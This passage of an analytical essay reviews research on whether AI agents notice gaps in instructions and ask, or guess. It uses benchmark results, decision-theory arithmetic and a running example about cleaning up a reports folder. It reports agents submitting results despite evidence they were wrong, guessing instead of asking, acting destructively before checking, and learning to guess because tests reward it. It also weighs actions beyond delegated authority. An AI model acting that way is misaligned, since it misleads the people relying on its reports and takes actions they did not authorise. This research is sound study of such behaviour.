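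An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score the questions as well as the finished work. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall *R* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In their example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%. An agent that asked one good question and missed the other four gaps would score 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50. That ranking makes sense if questions are a heavy burden and mistakes do little harm, but not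 if a missed gap means lost audit records.

The table shows how the first four models did. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Database tasks solved: full information / has to ask | Database gaps found | Software tasks solved: full information / has to ask | Software gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 34.6% |
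| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 23.5% |

The fall in tasks solved overstates how often these models miss gaps, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others. It will find all four in about 14% of runs, and it has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% of the database tasks, roughly what one would expect from an agent that notices most gaps but not all.

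Every model except GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex found far fewer gaps in software than in databases. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a standard answer without noticing it. A database question about how one company defines a late payment has no standard answer, so the omission is easier to spot. If they are right, the general knowledge that helps a reader fill ordinary gaps also makes unusual ones harder to notice.

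### Gaps that appear only after work begins

Many gaps can't be detected from the instruction alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database questions and the simulated colleague but no access to the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the question. An agent has to open the database and see seven columns with similar names to discover that "overall rating" is unclear.

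An assistant that has only read "Clean up the reports folder before the audit" can't ask about the draft that explains the third-quarter revenue figure, because it doesn't know the draft exists. Questions asked before starting will miss gaps like this, so the assistant also has to keep checking as it works, even though by then it has a plan and less reason to doubt its reading of the request.

Agents differ a lot in how often they stop to ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing details, drawn from the LHAW variants of Pu and colleagues. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. Asking that late is harmless if the agent has only read files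 so far, but not if it has already deleted some.

### Recognising a gap without acting on it

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may not have noticed that something is missing, or it may have noticed and carried on. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They asked ten models to answer the questions in one setting and to judge whether each question was ambiguous in another.

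Most models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging whether questions were ambiguous. But when answering, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases, and most did so less often. The models were old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best of those tested.

Su and Cardie describe this as models knowing about ambiguity without showing it, but the models may detect ambiguity less well than that suggests, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. Suppose a model labels 70% of ambiguous questions and 55% of clear ones as ambiguous. In this sample, that label would raise the probability that a question is ambiguous from 57.5% to only 63%. Such weak evidence gives the model little reason to interrupt the user. The prompt in the first setting also told the models to answer directly, and a wrong guess about a film wastes only a few seconds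 of the user's time.

When Su and Cardie gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But the models didn't get better at recognising ambiguity, and they asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages seem to have shown the models that an answer was available, but not whether it answered the question the user had in mind. For the same reason, an assistant that finds a folder called "reports" may not look for a second one.

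Agents doing longer tasks sometimes state the problem outright and then ignore it. Trinh and colleagues had a model classify more than 3,600 failures on HiL-Bench. In 20 of these, all on database tasks, Opus 4.6 could ask for help but pursued the wrong goal or invented something. In eight of the 20, it submitted its result despite having clear evidence that the result was wrong. GPT-5.4 tended to go wrong earlier, before it had any doubts. For example, when a task called for mentorship badges, it searched for badges of any kind.

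*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that has an agent write down two numbers at every step, one for its doubt about the request and one for its confidence in the next action. If the doubt passes a set threshold, the agent has to ask for clarification. The prompt tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. That is a good test for telling indifference from omission, but it doesn't help an agent that has dropped a word without noticing.

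### Searching instead of asking

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference in web research. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. At one to three steps in each question, the description fits more than one candidate, leaves out a criterion or gets a fact wrong. A simulated user can supply a clue that resolves the problem.

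Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the unclear steps. Those that guessed straight away got past 56.5%, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 51.9%. Tao and colleagues think that an agent that searches repeatedly has often already seen several candidates, so it has evidence of the ambiguity but keeps looking for an answer that only the user has.

The effect of asking is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the agents chose their own strategies. They may have searched longest at the hardest steps, which would explain why agents that searched did worse than those that guessed immediately. The clues were also designed to identify the right candidate, and a real user might not remember anything so useful.

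Agents noticed factual errors more easily than descriptions that fitted several things. An error conflicts with what the agent finds, much as an order about guns being carried away conflicted with the stationary battery at Balaclava. When a description fits two candidates, the first one an agent finds looks correct, so nothing prompts the agent to search for the other.

A reminder in the prompt helped agents notice unclear steps but improved their final answers much less. Averaged over ten models, the score for detecting ambiguity, which combines precision and recall like Ask-F1, rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. An agent facing three unclear steps can notice two more than before and still get the answer wrong.

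### Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask

Noticing a gap and asking a good question about it are different skills. On DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were good. MiniMax-M2.7 asked roughly nine times as many questions, but only 60.7% of them led to progress. *QuestBench* (2025) tested the second skill alone by giving models reasoning problems with one fact missing and scoring whether they picked the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98% of one set of school maths problems but on only 50% of the logic problems. Even when a fact is known to be missing, identifying it requires understanding the problem.

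*ClarEval* (2026) is a benchmark of programming problems with vague or missing instructions. One request used the word "organize" where the user wanted a sorted list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and wrote code to sort the items by ID in ascending order.

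A good test should include clear instructions as well as unclear ones, because otherwise an agent can do well by always asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real software problems, either in full or shortened to leave out important details. One prompt told the agent that it could ask questions, another that it should check it had everything it needed, and a third that asking was critical to success. Each cell in the table shows how often the agent asked about the shortened problems, then about the full ones.

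| Model | Allowed to ask | Told to check | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Llama asked questions about complete problems as often as incomplete ones, so its questions don't indicate whether it noticed a gap. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model in the table that asked more about incomplete problems under the strongest prompt without also asking more about complete ones. These figures cover only the first three turns, so an agent that noticed a gap later would count as having missed it.

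When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened problems, with relative gains of up to 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full instructions, while Llama reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask what behaviour the user wanted. DeepSeek often asked immediately about technical details, including some it could have found in the code and others the user was unlikely to know.

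### Separating the checking from the work

People who interview customers about software miss ambiguities partly because they are busy following the conversation, as Spoletini and colleagues found with their students. The same may be true of agents. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent spot missing information and another write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both.

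*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a developer's account of the study, adds that the same model solved 54.8% of tasks without asking and 70.4% with full instructions. The single agent therefore closed about two fifths of that gap, and the pair closed nearly all of it. The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks. On the rest, it succeeded about as often as an agent that couldn't ask, so not asking seems to have done almost no harm. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of tasks, and nearly three times as many on each, but solved the same share.

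*CONTRA* (2026) first collects many possible questions about a coding task, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With at most five questions allowed, it had the best balance of precision and recall among the methods tested on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Two of the other methods leave the decision to the model, and they often missed necessary questions.

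The second check should also help catch ambiguities that the first model resolved without noticing, since the checker hasn't committed to a plan. But a checker that is a copy of the same model may immediately interpret the task the same way. Edwards and Schuster's results show that such a checker often catches omissions. It is less clear whether it would catch an ambiguous phrase that seems clear to both copies.

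### Why models guess

Su and Cardie blame training, because human raters reward answers that look helpful, and a question usually looks less helpful than an answer. Trinh and colleagues also blame benchmarks, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that confirmed it.

Suppose an agent reaches a gap that it can fill correctly by luck one time in ten. If nobody is there to reply, asking scores nothing and guessing scores 0.1 on average. An agent trained on many tasks like this will learn to guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Giving it somebody to ask during the test doesn't undo that training.

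The software around a model also affects whether it asks about missing information. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial products that have their own tools for asking questions, and found that the agents hardly used those tools. Some products strongly discouraged questions once an agent had started writing code. With firmer instructions and a new tool for asking, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 53% of the tasks, up from 7%, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 15%, up from 3%.

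Codex improved most when its instructions said it would fail if it didn't ask questions, which raised the average number it asked from 0.5 to 4.7. The new wording can't have taught GPT-5.5 much about databases or software, so it could presumably have noticed many of the gaps it then asked about before the change. Claude Code responded more to the closing of a loophole that had let it skip a question whenever it thought the codebase held the answer. It had skipped questions whose answers weren't there, and closing the loophole raised its success rate by about a fifth.

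### Training agents to ask

If guessing is a learned habit, developers should be able to train a different one. Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks at a time. The model received 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

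These rewards imply a rule about when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a new hit is worth 0.3 points at once and another 0.25 at the end. If *p* is the probability that a question hits a gap, asking pays when

0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be more than about 15%. The threshold is the same whether a mistake would spoil a file name or destroy a database, so the reward teaches an agent to look for gaps but not to weigh how serious they are.

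On tasks it hadn't seen before, the trained model found more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and succeeded more often. A model trained only on databases also asked better questions about software, which Scale, the company behind HiL-Bench, calls the most important finding. Training only on software likewise improved questions about databases. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and hadn't just memorised which database terms tend to be unclear.

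Another explanation is that the model learned to expect gaps. Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three, so the model was never trained or tested on a task that required no questions. The penalty for irrelevant questions discourages indiscriminate asking, and precision did improve, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A stronger test would include some complete tasks, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding a question only if the answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, which might work better with such a mixture.

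### Planted gaps and obliging users

These tests measure how agents behave when a gap is fatal, but not how often fatal gaps occur, so they may exaggerate the problem. HiL-Bench excludes every gap that an experienced engineer could have filled with a common default, and most gaps in ordinary work are probably of that kind. A model that misses 40% of the remaining gaps may seldom miss one in a typical afternoon.

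The simulated colleague is also stricter than a real one. If an agent asks whether there is anything else it should know, a helpful person would mention the seven rating columns, but HiL-Bench treats such a broad question as irrelevant. The model that plays the colleague also rejects roughly one valid question in eleven. An agent that gets "irrelevant question" after a sensible question may well conclude that asking is pointless.

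Planted gaps can also differ from real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened problems with real problem reports that human reviewers had marked as incomplete. The real ones contained more code snippets, error messages and instructions for reproducing the fault, which help an agent work out what is wrong. Some real reports were just as vague, though. In ClarEval, according to its developer, the rewritten requests scored 4.12 for naturalness, against 4.25 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

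Simulated users always have an answer, reply at once and never lose patience, so agents look better in these tests than they would in an office, where a manager may be in a meeting. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tried to correct for this with 6,120 conversations involving six kinds of simulated user, some of them less cooperative. The ten models it tested still consistently asked too little. Artificial users may therefore distort measurements of how much asking helps more than measurements of how rarely models ask.

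I think the objection holds for the headline figures but not for the comparisons. Planted gaps can't explain why the same model finds 61% of gaps when it can look around and 11% when it can't, or why two agents notice gaps that one overlooks.

### The newest models

Agents have improved quickly since the first HiL-Bench results in April 2026. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had these scores in early December. They appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

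| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

Opus 4.6 averaged 24% over the two kinds of task in the original paper but scores 38.3% on the current leaderboard, so the test or the way Scale Labs runs it must have changed. The best current score should therefore be compared with the 38.3%, and it is still twice as high. An agent can't solve these tasks without filling nearly all the gaps, so the leading models must now be finding most of them. Needless questions don't lower the pass rate, so it doesn't show how many the models ask.

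Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, since two thirds of the tasks are public and developers can train on similar ones using a published reward. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below GPT-5.5 at 39.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7. These drops are easier to explain if noticing gaps depends on what developers choose to train than if it comes automatically with general ability.

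The contrast with ordinary coding tests supports the second explanation. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the instructions are meant to be complete. On HiL-Bench, the same model scores 57.0. The tests differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so missed gaps can't explain the whole difference. But a manager who has watched an agent complete many well-specified jobs has learned little about whether it will notice when she leaves something out.

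## When a question is worth its cost

An agent that notices a gap still has to decide whether to ask about it. An assistant who queried every file name in the reports folder would miss very little, but the manager would soon wish she had done the job herself. Decision theory offers a rule. Ask if the result you expect after hearing the answer, minus the cost of asking, is better than the result you expect from the best thing you could do now:

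Σ P(*o*) maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *o*] − *k* > maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)]

Here *a* is an action, *U*(*a*) is how well that action would turn out for the manager, *o* is an answer she might give and *k* is the cost of asking. On the left, the assistant hears her answer first and can choose a different action for each one, while on the right it must choose a single action without hearing the answer. The difference between the two sides before subtracting *k* is the value of information, and Pranav M R and colleagues define the worth of a clarifying question the same way.

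An answer that takes no time or effort to get can't lower the expected result, because the assistant could always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, which they trace to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. They assume that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and that the question changes only what the assistant knows, not what the manager wants.

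### Scoring the reports folder

Suppose "clean up" means either organising the files or deleting them, and the results have these scores.

| | She wants organising | She wants deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant organises | 10 | 6 |
| Assistant deletes | −100 | 10 |

Organising the files by mistake scores 6 because she can still delete them. Deleting them by mistake scores −100 because last night's backup failed. Asking a question subtracts 1 and gets a reliable answer, so asking always scores 9.

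With the same level of confidence, the assistant should act in one case and ask in another. If it is 90% sure she wants organising, organising yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so it should go ahead. If it is 90% sure she wants deletion, deleting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and organising yields 6.4, so it should ask.

More generally, if *p* is the probability that she wants deletion, organising yields 10 − 4*p* and deleting yields 110*p* − 100. The assistant should organise without asking when *p* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and about 99.1%, and delete without asking when it is higher. If the assistant can't reach her, it should organise unless it is more than about 96.5% sure she wants deletion.

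Asking is worthwhile over such a wide range of probabilities that a rough estimate is often good enough. With the disk full, the chance that she wanted organising is 0.2, 0.43 or 0.56 in the Rational Speech Acts calculations, depending on how carefully she chooses her words and whether the assistant takes that into account. The assistant should ask in all three cases.

An answer is worth at most about 3.9 points here. If she is presenting to the board and interrupting her would lose 4 points, the assistant should use its best guess, which will nearly always be to organise. Not every reader is free to guess instead of asking. A firm bidding for a government contract, for example, may have a legal duty to ask about an obvious ambiguity.

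The calculation changes if her answers are unreliable. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want the files deleted or organised, but expects that when she wants them organised, she will reply "delete" one time in twenty because she is in a hurry. After hearing "delete", it can be only 95% sure that she means it. Deleting would then yield 4.8 and organising 6.2, so it should organise whatever she says, and asking gains nothing. A question that named the files might get an answer reliable enough to act on.

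### Reducing uncertainty or improving the result

Some methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, which can differ from how much the answer is worth. When the assistant is 90% sure of either reading, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, but a free answer is worth 0.4 points if the likely wish is organising and 3.6 if it is deletion. Uncertainty peaks at one bit when the two wishes are equally likely, where an answer is worth 2 points. The answer is worth most when the assistant is 96.5% sure of deletion, although its uncertainty is then only about 0.22 bits.

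A question can also reveal something that doesn't matter to the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, imagine an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer would reveal a preference that both flights satisfy equally.

INTENT-SIM, a method from Zhang and Choi, measures uncertainty about what the user means. A model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. When the original question was how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston "has", 80% of the simulated answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. A more even split is a stronger reason to ask the user.

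INTENT-SIM separates doubt about the request from ignorance of the facts. If a model can't produce the number of Grammys Houston won, clarifying the question won't help. But on GPT-3 and Llama 2, both long obsolete, INTENT-SIM was only slightly better than chance at identifying requests that clarification would help. The probability that it ranked such a request above one that clarification wouldn't help was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63. Even a perfect measure of entropy wouldn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Zhang and Choi leave that to whoever sets the limit on how many questions the system may ask.

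Reducing uncertainty can still be a useful proxy. In simulated customer service, training a model with the reward from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* raised its success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. The proxy works best when most of the missing information affects the outcome and one mistake is about as bad as another. These conditions roughly hold for answering trivia questions, but not for deleting files.

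### When the user can correct a mistake

So far the assistant's action has been final. Suppose instead that the manager will look at the folder this afternoon, and that telling the assistant to delete the files then would subtract 1 from the value she gets, just as answering a question does. Organising first now yields 10 − *p*, which beats the 9 from asking unless she is certain to want deletion. This is because she has to correct the assistant only when it has guessed wrong, whereas she would have to answer a question every time.

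If she won't look until the morning of the audit, having to correct the mistake might reduce the value of the outcome by 3. At 90% belief in deletion, organising first would then yield 7.3, so the assistant should ask. The possibility of a later correction never justifies deleting first, because she can't restore the only copies. Correction also depends on her noticing the mistake.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system based on assistance games that makes this comparison before each reply. One of their examples is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions.

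REVOIR starts by having a language model list five things the user might mean and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability. The model then drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each of the five intentions. The average rating, weighted by probability, is the value of answering now.

The model first writes five candidate questions and answers each as the user would, once for each intention. After every simulated reply, it revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. REVOIR averages the ratings for each candidate, subtracts a penalty for the exchange, and asks the best question only if it scores higher than answering now. It repeats this after each real reply. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can miss a question that is mainly useful for preparing another.

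Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages for length. There is no penalty up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant's message and 50 for the user's, and at twice the limit the penalty equals the value of a perfect answer. When the user can correct an answer, REVOIR also counts the information the correction would provide.

They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user and a model that scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. REVOIR and the method that maximises information gain both had budgets of 300 and 150 words.

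| How the assistant decides | Questions, if its answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Maximises information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 9.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.57 |

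The model scored only 0.62 when it was given the right answer and had to restate it in its own words, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR scored barely higher than ordinary reasoning. Its main advantage is that it needed less from the user when corrections were possible, whereas every other method that asked questions needed more. This advantage disappeared with the smallest budget, where REVOIR's total rose from 1.9 questions to 2.2 questions and corrections.

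With ordinary reasoning, the larger Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and gave clearly worse answers than REVOIR did. When GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort was set above "low", it asked for very few clarifications and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra effort to write a better answer instead of considering whether they needed more information.

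When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had to answer at once but could reason first, it tended to cover several readings. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four versions. These answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every reading of a factual question may add only a few seconds of reading for the user, but an assistant can't cover every reading when they require conflicting actions, such as keeping and deleting the same file.

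The results were stronger on ADAPT, where a simulated household robot cooks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

REVOIR achieved those scores with examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as always asking, but with one-eleventh as many questions. It therefore seems to ask fewer questions because it skips worthless ones, while much of its higher score comes from the information about what people tend to want.

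All the users in these tests were simulated. Nine people read some of the CondAmbigQA conversations and agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may correct an assistant less often than the simulated users in REVOIR's tests did, because they don't mind the error or haven't noticed it.

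### Learning which questions help

REVOIR estimates the value of a question by simulating the conversation. CLEAT measures it during training by comparing runs that start from the same point with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would. The difference in average score is the value of that question. A small additional model learns to predict this difference, and the finished agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

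This comparison doesn't credit a question for success the agent would have had anyway. It also shows that a question's value depends on which agent asks it. Training can raise that value by making the agent better at using answers, or lower it by making the agent better at working without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictions while the agent kept learning, the agent's scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

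With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative. Using information gain to choose which questions to explore during training improved results in four of six settings compared with no guidance, but made them worse in airline and telecoms support, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work. Guidance by measured value did better than information gain in all six. CLEAT needs to replay a conversation from the same moment many times, which nobody can do with a real customer, and it chooses from a fixed list of things to ask about.

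In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to learn what is usually worth asking about in software work. They removed one to three kinds of information from real problem reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%.

The study used Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the kinds of information. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average difference a contributor makes across every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither an error message nor a version number, 40% with only the message, 24% with only the version, and 50% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 23. The version adds 4 or 10, so its share is 7, and the two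 shares add up to the full 30-point gain.

Error information had the largest value in the real data, followed by details of how to write the fix. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative. The values also come from a statistical model of which reports led to success, so they show association rather than the effect of asking any one question.

An important question is useless if the user can't answer it. A person reporting a bug can usually share an error log, but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions without repeating itself or asking for facts already in the report. On 250 test tasks, the coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. It solved 36.8% with the trained model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference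 of three tasks, but the trained model asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

Answerability mattered most. Without it in the training reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of the questions counted as answerable, meaning that the original report contained the answer. Real users may know things they didn't write down, so the true share could be higher.

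Training also improved an image assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues rewarded for recovering hidden details. When the assistant could ask one question per detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2% with a patient simulated user. Recovery without questions stayed near 14%, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When it could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too soon and recovered less. That isn't surprising, since the number of questions was fixed during training and the model never had to learn when another was worthwhile.

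### What questions cost people

The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of the burden on a user. In the study with 76 people, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per image from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. But the trained assistant asked longer questions and got longer answers, so people read and wrote 267 words per image instead of 195. They still finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534. Which assistant was less work depends on whether a person cares more about the time or the amount of reading and writing.

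The participants could answer up to 15 questions per image and had been promised a bonus for good results, yet half the time they stopped after three or fewer. They had set aside time for the task, whereas a question to the office manager may interrupt something else, and how much that disrupts her depends on what she is doing. REVOIR penalizes long messages but not interruptions, so it would give a short question the same value whether she was waiting for news or in the middle of a meeting.

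The best evidence from everyday work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons.

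| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
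| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The rule would recommend asking more on harder tasks if those tasks leave more room for serious mistakes. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nearly a third of the time, users interrupted to supply context or corrections, and in some of these cases the agent perhaps should have asked.

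Experienced users relied more on correction. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This fits the arithmetic on corrections, because someone who can spot a mistake quickly loses less by letting the agent guess. Software is also unusually easy to test and undo.

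Late corrections can take a lot of work even there. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt to Claude Code led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A wrong guess can be hard to find in that much material. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of actions by agents on Anthropic's public platform appeared to be irreversible. If that rate held for Claude Code and such actions were evenly spread, about 8% of prompts would lead to at least one. They are probably concentrated in particular kinds of work, where asking first makes more sense.

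### What the rule can't supply

Someone has to provide the scores and probabilities, and the probabilities matter more. If a mistaken deletion scored −20 instead of −100, the assistant should still ask until it was 96.7% sure that deletion was intended, instead of 99.1%. But if the assistant deletes whenever it is 99.5% sure, and is right only 95% of the time at that confidence level, deleting scores 4.5 on average, half of what asking would.

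Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may have no reliable starting probabilities. REVOIR's starting probabilities come from a language model's scores out of ten. If those scores are whole numbers and there are two readings, scores of 10 and 1 give the likelier reading a probability of 91%, and scores of 10 and 0 give it 100%. The 99.1% needed before deleting falls between these two values. Such coarse scores are adequate for deciding whether to ask about a film, where being somewhat wrong does little harm.

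More accurate probabilities for the listed readings wouldn't help with a reading that nobody has listed. Suppose the assistant is rightly 99.5% sure that the manager wants the old files deleted rather than organised, so deleting yields 9.45 and seems better than asking. But the assistant has not considered a 2% chance that she wants them deleted except for the draft explaining the third-quarter revenue figure. If losing that draft also counts as −100, deleting yields only about 7.3.

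Asking "Shall I organise the files or delete them?" wouldn't reveal the exception, because she would say "delete". Showing her a list of the files might. But an assistant that considers only two readings would expect to learn no more from her reply to the list than from her reply to the short question, and the list takes her longer to read, so the rule would rank it lower. The assistant could reserve some probability for "something else", but the calculation gives no way to set that probability or to estimate how bad a mistake would be under a reading the assistant hasn't thought of.

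## What an agent may do when its instructions do not say

Delegating a task also delegates some authority, and an assistant can be sure of the goal without knowing how far that authority goes. Suppose the office manager tells an assistant, "Clean up the reports folder before the audit," and explains that she wants the auditors to find the final accounts there without sorting through old versions. The assistant now knows the purpose of the task. Its login lets it move, share or delete any file on the drive, but only because the firm gives every assistant the same login.

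| Possible step | Would it serve her purpose? | Has she authorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and rename the quarterly accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Move old versions into an archive subfolder | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Delete old versions | Yes | Unclear |
| Delete the trip reports in the other folder | No | No |
| Email the auditors to ask which files they need | Yes | Probably not |

More evidence about the goal wouldn't resolve the cases in the third row. The manager may be certain that she wants old versions out of the way and still expect to choose which ones to destroy. Emailing the auditors might produce the most useful answer, but as head of finance she probably wants to control what the firm tells them.

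### An order for sugar

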